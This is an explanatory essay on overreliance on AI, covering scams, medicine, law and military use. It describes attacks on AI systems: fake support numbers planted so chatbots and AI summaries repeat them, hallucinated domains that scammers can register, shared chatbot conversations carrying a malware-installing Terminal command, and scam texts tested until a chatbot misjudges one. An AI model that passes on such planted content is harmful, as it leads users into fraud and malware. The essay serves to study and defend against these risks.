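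Judging one email is also easier than recognizing most of the fraud that costs people money. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) points out that AI phishing detectors typically look at single messages, and that the usual tests don't capture fraud that unfolds slowly over a conversation.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, shows why this matters. Phishing and spoofing drew the most complaints of any crime type (191,561), but accounted for only $216 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion. (The true share for phishing is probably larger, since a stolen password can lead to a loss that the FBI counts under another heading.)

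A typical cryptocurrency investment scam begins with a text or dating app message. The conversation moves to a private chat, where the scammer introduces the victim to supposed experts and a fake trading site. The site shows false profits, so the victim invests more. A chatbot might recognize the scheme if the victim described all of it, but might find nothing wrong with any one message. The victim also has to think to ask, and these scams work by making the scammer seem trustworthy.

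### When the answer leads to the scammer

The host of a podcast by AARP, the American organization for older people, repeats the familiar advice to hang up on an unexpected call from a company and call back on a number you know is valid. He adds that finding a valid number is the critical part, because criminals have learned to plant fake ones where people search.

In 2024, Dave Gaudreau, a former provincial politician in Canada, needed help moving his Facebook app to a new phone, according to heise online's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters*. He searched for a support number and found one, but he suspected a scam. He asked Meta's chatbot in Facebook Messenger whether the number was real, and it replied that it was a legitimate Facebook support number. Meta has no telephone support for users. When he called, the man who answered persuaded him to install an app, and the scammers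 then used his PayPal account to buy a $500 gift card. They also tried to buy Bitcoin with his credit card, but his bank blocked the purchase.

Gaudreau had the habit of checking. He doubted the number and tried to confirm it before he called, which is more than many people would do. He asked the company's chatbot, which was a bad way to confirm it but a sensible choice, since a company's chatbot ought to have the company's phone number.

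Google's AI summaries have given people false customer service numbers, which they called without checking them elsewhere. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a customer of Swiggy, an Indian delivery firm, who searched for its helpline and got a number from a summary, although Swiggy offers support only by chat. The person who answered asked the customer to share their screen and accept a payment request. Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number* describes a man who looked for the cruise line Royal Caribbean's number and reached a scammer who knew the prices and pickup points of its shuttles in Venice.

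Google said in 2025 that it had acted against the scam phone numbers it knew of, but Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) shows that new reports were still appearing in March 2026.

This kind of fraud is older than AI summaries. Scammers post their phone number on review sites and message boards as if it belonged to a company, and if it appears often enough, a search engine may start to show it. AARP had already heard from people who searched for customer service at Wells Fargo or the insurer Geico and clicked on a scammer's link. An AI summary may increase the risk by presenting one number as the answer, with less indication of its source. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who see a summary call false numbers more often than people who see ordinary search results.

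#### Wrong web addresses

Chatbots also give out wrong login pages. In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that 33 of the 97 different web domains in the answers (34%) did not belong to the brand. Netcraft concludes that more than one user in three could end up at a site the brand doesn't own.

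The 34% is a share of the different domains given, not of the answers, so that conclusion doesn't follow. If a model answers 100 such questions about one bank, and gives the real address 95 times and a different wrong one each of the other five times, five of its six domains are wrong even though 95% of its answers are right. None of the 33 domains in Netcraft's test led to a working scam. Twenty-eight were unregistered or had no content, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

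Netcraft found one live case in which someone asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login page and the top link was a fake. Anyone could have built the fake page with a free Google tool.

The empty addresses are a risk because a scammer can register them, as attackers have done with the names of software packages that coding models invent. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, collected 2.1 million different web addresses from two small 2025 models, using prompts designed to provoke mistakes. The answers pointed to about 250,000 unregistered domains. Security systems had already flagged about 0.6% of the addresses as malicious, mostly for malware, and around one in 1,000 addresses was a phishing page.

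Models tend to invent some of the same domains repeatedly, so an attacker can predict which ones are worth buying. The company's researchers also predicted domains this way, and had some on their watch list 18 to 51 days before someone registered them. Their prompts were unlike ordinary questions, so the 0.6% doesn't measure how often a normal user would encounter a malicious address.

#### Other people's chats

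In a third kind of case, the victim never asks the chatbot anything. ChatGPT and Grok let users publish a conversation as a web page, and scammers have published conversations that contain harmful instructions. Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* describes a Mac user who searched for a way to clear disk space and clicked on a sponsored link to such a conversation. The conversation included an instruction to paste a command into Terminal, the program that runs typed commands, and the command installed software that steals data.

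Checking the address wouldn't have helped, because the page really was on ChatGPT's website. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the original report, notes that people routinely copy such commands from forums and support pages, so the request didn't seem odd. Tech Edition (2025) describes a similar campaign, found by Kaspersky, that targeted people trying to install ChatGPT's browser. Readers can recognize the trick when someone else asked the question and the answer tells them to paste a command into their computer.

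### What an attacker does to a good average

Scammers can choose messages that a chatbot misjudges, so a chatbot that judges 99% of suspicious messages correctly protects people less than it would if its mistakes were random. Suppose a scammer writes 100 versions of a fake bank text and tests them on a popular chatbot, which recognizes 99 as fake. He sends the remaining one to 100,000 people. Everyone who asks the chatbot about that text gets a wrong answer, even though it judged 99% of the versions correctly.

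A chatbot may give the right phone number for 99 companies in 100 and the wrong number every time for the one company where a scammer has planted a fake one online. A customer of that company can't detect the error from the chatbot's good record on other companies. Asking again may produce the same fake number, and so may asking a second chatbot that draws on the same web pages.

Real attacks are less reliable than this because chatbots differ, companies update them, and a scammer can't know which one a victim will ask. Discarding 99 drafts also takes some effort. Developers can make models harder to fool, too. *Attacks by Content* (2025) found that Grok 3 was misled by unreliable sources less often when its instructions included warnings like "do not blindly trust sources".

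The attacker also makes mistakes more harmful, so more answers are worth checking. A reader who follows an invented login address to a dead page loses a minute. Once a scammer owns the address, the same mistake can empty the reader's bank account, even though the chatbot makes it no more often than before.

So a useful check has to rely on something the scammer could not have prepared, such as the phone number printed on a bank card rather than one a chatbot found on the open web.

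### What people would have done without the chatbot

A chatbot that is sometimes wrong can still reduce fraud if people would otherwise have checked nothing. People were poor at checking before chatbots existed, and training hasn't helped much. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) reports on ten simulated phishing campaigns run over eight months on more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organization. Trained employees fell for the fake emails less often than untrained ones, but the difference was less than two percentage points.

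Whether AI makes people easier to defraud depends heavily on what they would do without it. In an invented example, 100 people receive a fake bank text. Without AI, 30 would call the number on their card and 70 would tap the link and lose money.

| What the 100 people do | Losses if the chatbot recognizes the fake for 80 of every 100 who ask | Losses if the scammer has prepared a text that fools it every time |
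|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks a chatbot | 70 | 70 |
| Everyone asks a chatbot and follows its reply | 20 | 100 |
| The same 30 still call the bank, and the other 70 follow the chatbot | 14 | 70 |

With an ordinary fake, replacing the phone call with the chatbot saves 50 people from being defrauded. With the prepared fake, 30 people lose their money because of the switch, all of them careful people who would otherwise have made the call. Overall, the switch does harm only if the chatbot recognizes fewer than 30% of the fakes people actually receive. In both cases, people do best when they use the chatbot and still make the call.

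The dispute about AI and fraud is therefore largely about which row describes real behavior. If chatbots mainly reach people who never checked anything, they probably prevent more fraud than they cause. Gaudreau was trying to be careful, so his case fits the more worrying possibility. But a handful of reported cases can't show how common that is, especially since the news seldom covers people whom a chatbot warned in time.

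### Why the fraud figures can't settle it

Losses reported to the FBI have risen every year since 2020, so it is tempting to blame AI.

| Year | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion |

The timing of fraud losses doesn't fit well with the idea that relying on AI makes people easier to defraud. Losses more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. Losses then took three years to double again. They might have grown even more slowly without AI, so the trend doesn't rule out an effect, but it isn't evidence of one on its own.

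In its 2025 report, the FBI also counted 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. In these cases the victim reported signs that the criminal had used AI, for example to clone a relative's voice or to make a video of a celebrity recommending an investment. The figures don't show whether the victim had relied on a chatbot. The FBI's tables for victims aged 60 and over list no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to examine.

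The count is doubtful even as a measure of criminals' use of AI, because victims often can't tell when AI was used. Investment complaints mentioning AI accounted for $632 million of the more than $8 billion in reported investment losses. The FBI says this shows that many victims don't realize AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because many of the scammers may have written their own messages.

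Most scam victims never report to the FBI. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), only 13% of victims said they had reported the scam to federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults, and 6% said they had personally fallen victim to a scam in 2025. That would be roughly 16 million people, while the FBI received about one million complaints about internet crime of every kind.

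Investigators could start by asking each victim whether they had consulted a chatbot and what it replied. They would also need to ask people who received the same scam and lost nothing. If two thirds of those people had asked a chatbot, compared with a third of the victims, that would suggest chatbots helped people avoid the scam, even though the figure for victims would look alarming on its own.

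## Do doctors, lawyers and officials catch AI errors?

Most people have no training in spotting a fake bank text, but doctors and lawyers have spent years learning to judge the kind of answer they might ask an AI for. They can also lose their license over a bad enough mistake. If knowledge and responsibility protect people from overreliance, we should see that in their work.

### Doctors given wrong advice

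*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and was free to consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside the usual medical references. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

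Three physicians graded the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had received which advice. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given some wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, and it is probably between 8 and 20. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with some wrong advice.

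These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the advice given to the group that did worse was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the gap among those who did was probably larger.

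However, the trial had no group without AI, so some of the 28-point difference may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other. It also had no untrained doctors, so we can't tell whether the course made doctors better at catching errors.

Experience does seem to help. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists thought a new AI system was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

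| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to rate the mammogram correctly, though they still got more than half of these wrong. A hospital with a good AI could therefore review months of results without noticing that its veterans are better than its novices at catching the AI's mistakes.

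A wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since the top two categories on the scale both normally lead to a biopsy. But in another mammography study, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly cleared the image. Eye tracking showed that they looked less often and more briefly at the cancer cases the AI had cleared. So at least some of them probably missed cancers because they looked less carefully, rather than because they weighed the evidence and sided with the AI.

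### What right advice is worth

Experiments with planted errors measure the harm from an AI's mistakes but not the benefit of its correct answers, so a hospital can't decide from them whether to use the AI. A study led by Sarah Jabbour measured both against a baseline, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Predictions from a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points. When the biased AI also explained its predictions, accuracy still fell by about nine points, so the explanations did little to expose the bias. A standard AI with explanations raised accuracy by over four points.

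Suppose a hospital's AI behaves like the standard model for most patients and like the biased one for the rest. At those rates, doctors would be more accurate on average with it than without it until the biased share reached about 30%. But a systematic bias affects the same kind of patient every time, so a higher average can hide consistently lower accuracy for one group.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times more likely. This probably means ten times the odds, in which case someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right about 91% of the time. When the AI support was wrong, people were less accurate than they were without AI.

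The people who gain most from an AI may also be the easiest for it to mislead. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI that looks for collapsed lungs, cites Taiwanese research in which the most junior readers improved the most, alongside the mammography results, in which the least experienced radiologists were the easiest to mislead. Emergency medicine specialists also improved in the collapsed-lung study, by 42.6 points on subtle cases.

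Doctors also make the opposite mistake and ignore an AI that is right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with a language model and 74% for those without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors with the model would have done better on these cases if they had relied on it more.

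That doesn't mean the model should replace doctors, because someone had already examined the patients in these written cases and picked out the relevant facts, which is much of a doctor's job in a clinic. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study from September 2026, came closer to a real appointment by having doctors interview simulated patients while an AI suggested diagnoses. It found signs of overreliance too. A wrong suggestion could do more harm during the interview than after it, because the doctor may then not ask the question that would have exposed the mistake.

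Whether patients are better off overall depends on how often the AI is wrong in practice, but researchers chose the error rate in these experiments. Evidence from real clinics is harder to interpret. In the Polish colonoscopy study, for example, the mix of patients changed at the same time as the doctors' tools.

### How an invented case reaches a court

Lawyers have a much easier check than doctors do. A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis may need another scan, but a lawyer who doubts a citation can look up the case in a couple of minutes and reject the citation if the case doesn't exist.

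Cases invented by AI get past lawyers partly because they look right. A citation follows a strict pattern of party names, volume, page and year, which a language model can easily imitate. The lawyer asks the AI to support an argument or polish a draft, and the invented case appears among real ones.

Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street law firm with more than 900 lawyers, filed an emergency motion with invented citations in a New York bankruptcy case despite having several checks in place. It apologized to the judge in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination*, 2026). The firm trains its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything," according to Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, and its office manual requires them to check every AI-generated citation before submitting anything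 to a court. The firm admitted that its lawyers didn't do this. Its ordinary citation checks also missed the errors, as did a secondary review (Carrier Management, 2026).

Several layers of review protect a firm only if each reviewer checks the work. A reviewer who assumes the previous one looked up the cases may read only for argument and style. Time pressure makes this more likely. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. One of them, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two.

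A lawyer may also skip the check because the AI has been right so often. That is riskier with a brief than with a single question, because a brief has many citations and one fake is enough to get the lawyer into trouble. If an AI invents 1% of its citations, a brief with 30 of them has about a 26% chance of containing at least one fake.

Specialized legal research tools can also produce errors. Many look up real documents before they answer, which should keep them from inventing cases. But a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that such tools still produce false material 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions may do better, but in April 2026 a US appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a product from Westlaw's publisher.

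Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in New Mexico, was appealing a client's murder conviction when he gave ChatGPT the trial transcript and other material to summarize. He then filed a brief containing witnesses who didn't exist and testimony that nobody gave. The only way to catch this was to compare the brief with the transcript, since looking up cases would not have revealed it. Aarons said he hadn't understood how far AI could make up facts, and a justice of the state's supreme court asked him whether he watched the news. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that in September 2026 the court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board.

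Aarons's client, who is serving life in prison, had much more to lose from a bad brief than the lawyer who decided whether to check it.

Some lawyers don't check properly even after someone else finds the error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another Delaware dispute, in which the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained made-up quotations. The lawyer who filed the brief admitted using AI without verifying the citations and submitted a corrected version the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the cases said. Checking whether a case supports an argument requires reading it, which takes longer than the minute or two needed to confirm that the case exists.

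### Why a count of cases is not a rate

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions about filings with AI-invented material. On October 10, 2026, it had 2,184 entries, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. That is roughly triple the 712 that Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported at the end of 2025.

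The list could be growing because people prepare more filings with AI, even if lawyers aren't getting more careless. It doesn't include the total number of AI-assisted filings, which has probably grown quickly too. Suppose lawyers use AI for 10,000 filings one year and courts find invented material in 200 of them, or 2%. The next year they use it for 100,000 filings and courts find invented material in 600, or 0.6%. The count has tripled, but the share of AI-assisted filings in which courts find invented material has fallen by more than two-thirds.

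The true rate could also be higher than the count suggests, because the list leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. Charlotin says it doesn't cover all fake citations, though it does include a few decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Judges and opposing lawyers are also more alert than in 2023, so they may be catching errors they would once have missed, which would raise the count even if lawyers' behavior hadn't changed.

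More of the American entries involve people who filed without a lawyer (885) than involve lawyers (587). Entries involving lawyers have still risen steeply, from four in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 12. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction, and the median sum of money, in the cases that had one, was $3,000.

To estimate how often lawyers miss AI errors, someone could draw a random sample of filings, look up every citation in them and ask the lawyers whether they had used AI. Even a few hundred filings would be more informative than the whole list.

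Courts have one advantage over hospitals in catching errors, because the opposing side has a reason to look for them, whereas patients have no one paid to prove their doctor wrong.

### A government report

Government reports don't usually have an opponent to check them either. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the country's employment department, which had paid about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that don't exist and quoted a passage that was not in the court judgment it named. Deloitte acknowledged in a corrected version that it had used a generative AI tool.

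A university researcher noticed the errors after the department had published the report. So neither the firm that wrote it nor the officials who received it had checked the references well enough, though both had staff who could have. The researcher happened to know the field. If the report had been on a less interesting subject, it might not have reached a reader able to spot the errors.

### Friend or enemy

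Military AI raises the same problem with less time to check. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to decide whether airplanes belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten planes with some or all of their features hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each. On most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether the adviser was described as thoroughly tested or still in training.

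People changed their answer 23% of the time overall, but probably nearly half the time when the adviser disagreed with them. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so the adviser would contradict them on about half the rounds. They had no reason to change their answer on the rest.

Reliance on the AI varied with people's background in AI (their combined knowledge, familiarity and experience). The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate background, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

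The top of that curve is uncertain because only 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks on both AI knowledge questions. Changing an answer was also not always overreliance, since it was the right thing to do whenever the first answer was wrong. On average, participants identified only 2.65 of the five practice planes correctly, barely better than guessing. Someone who can hardly do a task should probably listen to a system described as thoroughly tested.

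Another of their results is better evidence that experience helps. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with little background in AI improved their answers in about half of the changes they made on the AI's advice, compared with nearly 70% for those with a lot. So people who knew more about AI seem to have been better at telling its good advice from its bad, which matters more than how often they followed it.

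The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, which seems to matter more than Horowitz and Kahn suggest. They argue that it makes little difference for a simple identification task that junior personnel would do. But the military would train those personnel to recognize aircraft, and in this experiment people who did better in practice relied on the advice less. Those who identified every practice plane correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

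Participants followed the human analyst more often than the AI when the adviser was thoroughly tested, but followed the AI more often when the adviser was still in training.

Horowitz (2026), writing about nuclear weapons, suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. The survey supports this only for people who already have a moderate background in AI. Moving from almost no background to some was associated with more reliance, and many soldiers now getting AI tools for the first time may be at that stage.

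### When the human nearly always agrees

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the American and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported in November 2026. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to pressing a button when prompted.

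Frequent agreement with an AI doesn't by itself show carelessness, as with programmers who approve an agent's commands. The quality of the checking depends on which recommendations the human rejects. Suppose an AI recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are mistakes, and an officer rejects 20. If the officer can spot mistakes, all 20 may be among the 50, leaving 30 mistakes. If the officer rejects targets more or less at random, only about one of the 20 will be a mistake, and about 49 mistakes will remain. In both cases a human was involved in every decision and agreed with the AI 98% of the time.

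So the agreement alone does less than it seems to. It gives investigators someone to hold responsible afterward, and it may delay a decision long enough for other information to arrive. Whether it prevents mistakes depends on what information the officer has that the AI lacks, and on whether there is time to use it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger from military AI comes from how people use and over-rely on it, more than from the technology itself.

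In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification system helped cause two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and got worse because standard practice was to leave the system on its automated settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Army and Navy air defense incidents as one of its three case studies of the downside of keeping a human in the loop.

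The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. In a randomized experiment it cites, 2,784 people labeled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favorably. An interface that adds steps to a correction can therefore lead people to accept more errors.

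Personal accountability doesn't always make people catch AI errors. Lawyers are personally responsible for what they file, yet some still file invented cases. Holding a military officer accountable also depends on whether anyone can establish afterward that the target was a mistake. The public details of the agreement Bessent described don't address how much time the officer has, what the screen shows, or who reviews the decision.

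## What keeps people checking?

Expertise and personal responsibility don't reliably make people catch an AI's errors, and in experiments, paying people for accuracy recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Researchers and companies have also tried changing what the AI shows, adding a step before people can accept its answer, and changing which answers people check. Most trials have measured whether these remedies reduce the errors people accept now, but not whether they preserve people's ability to judge without the AI later.

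### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think first. The idea is that people who have already reached their own answer will notice when the AI disagrees. The approach comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to avoid settling on a diagnosis too quickly.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. In the online study, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

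| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed, so forcing probably lowered accuracy on the meals the AI got right, from about 72% to 67% judging by the figures. If the gain and the loss stayed the same with a better AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. The five-point loss could be due to chance, and accepting a wrong answer often does more harm than rejecting a right one. Still, the result suggests saving forcing for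 decisions where errors have serious consequences.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not work detectably better than waiting for it or clicking a button. Any interruption may be enough, which would make the remedy easier to build. But a 30-second wait on each of 100 answers a day adds up to 50 minutes.

People found the forcing designs more complex. Across all the designs with AI, people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that picks the design its users rate highest could therefore pick the one that leads them to accept the most errors.

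Buçinca and colleagues also report that, when an answer had to include both the right ingredient and the best substitute, forcing was more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort than to people who don't. On the choice of ingredient alone, the two groups improved about equally. These results only partly support the worry that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think.

More recently, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on longer pieces of work. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. After reading the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind a step in the plan. A second group had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked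 "Proceed".

People asked about assumptions accepted fewer errors than people asked the what-if question, but neither group differed detectably from people asked no question. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, those asked about assumptions had lower odds of judging the work correctly than those asked nothing. The researchers nonetheless conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively.

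The groups should also have been about the same size, because the researchers assigned people to them in rotation, but 60 people finished in the group with no question and only 45 in the assumptions group. Those who finished despite the extra work may have been more careful than those who quit, which would make the remedy look more effective than it is.

This experiment can't show whether deciding first works, because everyone had read and rated the draft before the questions appeared. Neither experiment tested people later without the AI. In the health-claims trial that Trattner uses as an example, one AI asked for people's judgment before giving its verdict, but the results a week later were too uncertain to show whether this had helped. So cognitive forcing can lead people to accept fewer errors in the moment, but its effect on later skill is unknown.

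### Explanations and sources

Explanations often make people worse at catching an AI's mistakes, even though they give people something to check. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. People seem to treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without examining its content.

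*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations against links to sources. The study's 308 participants were given eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, along with answers from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
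|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| An explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations raised people's agreement with the AI's right answers by 11 points and with its wrong ones by about five. They can therefore increase overreliance and still leave people more accurate overall, especially if the AI is usually right. Sources worked better because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

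Sources would probably help more if people opened them, but 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Some of the gap may be because careful people open sources more often. Even people who opened a source accepted the AI's wrong answer nearly two thirds of the time, although the sources were generally accurate.

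Some explanations did expose the AI's mistakes. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. As in the maze experiments, explanations help when they make errors easy to see, though most people missed even these contradictions.

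Questioning the chatbot further is a poor substitute for opening a source. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then gave them follow-up prompts to try, such as telling ChatGPT it was wrong. People changed their answer in only three of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 of them.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also compared aids for verifying AI answers, including the source document itself. An AI-written explanation led people to accept more answers and detect fewer errors. They didn't report trusting the explanation more than the other aids, so asking users which aid they trust would not have revealed the problem.

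The kind of explanation an AI gives may matter for security analysts. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) had 12 analysts and 12 graduate students judge simulated alerts that came with an AI's recommendation. They were right 65% of the time when a bar showed the AI's confidence, and 71% when the AI gave its reasons in prose. This rose to 78% when the AI showed what would have changed its recommendation. For example, it might say that the alert would matter less if the sender's address weren't on a list of known threats, which gives an analyst a fact to look up. People did best, at 82%, with a confidence bar and reasons they could choose to open.

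These what-if explanations took the most time and effort, and novices tended to trust the prose too much. Each percentage is based on only 96 judgments. Rajhans had no group without explanations and did not report people's performance separately for cases where the AI was wrong. The study may help a designer choose between explanations, but it doesn't show that any of them reduces overreliance.

In a large experiment, people accepted fewer errors when AI answers included sources. Explanations alone have tended to make people accept more errors. None of these studies tested whether sources or explanations preserve skill.

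### Required verification steps

A program can also remove the temptation to skip checking by requiring users to check an answer before they continue. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) tested this with 477 people and an AI assistant that spread misinformation. Some people had no way to verify its answers in the chat, some saw only a cue to verify them, some could choose to verify them, and some had to.

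People who acted on the verification feature found the misinformation less credible. That was the right response, but checking might make people more suspicious of all answers, including true ones. The experiment measured how credible the information seemed, so it provides only indirect evidence that required checks reduce errors, and no evidence about later skill.

Outside the laboratory, people can complete a required step without doing the check. Sullivan & Cromwell required its lawyers to verify every AI-generated citation, but invented citations still reached the court. Claude Code required users to click to grant permission, and most of the paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

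A required step would probably work better if people couldn't complete it without looking at the source. A law firm could make lawyers paste in the sentence from each judgment that supports their argument. This would take several minutes per citation, but unless the lawyer asked an AI for the sentence, it would catch invented cases and real cases that don't support the argument.

### AI that asks or hints

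If an AI gives a hint instead of an answer, the person still has to do some of the work. Of the seven remedies, giving hints has the best evidence on how people perform without AI. In the Turkish school trial, a tutor that withheld answers didn't lower exam scores as the plain chatbot did, but students who used it scored no better than those who used books and notes. The exam came right after practice, so the trial doesn't show that hints preserve skill for months.

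Some evidence also comes from tools that do give an answer. According to Ghosh and colleagues, explaining why an AI chose one option over a plausible alternative has sometimes helped people learn without making them less accurate in the meantime. They also describe a programming study in which beginners had to spell out their reasoning step by step before getting AI-written code, which kept them mentally engaged and prevented passive copying.

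An AI can also point people to evidence and leave the decision to them. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests which information about a security alert to look at. It shows evidence for and against each type of attack but doesn't recommend one. In a trial with 13 people who were not security analysts, accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%.

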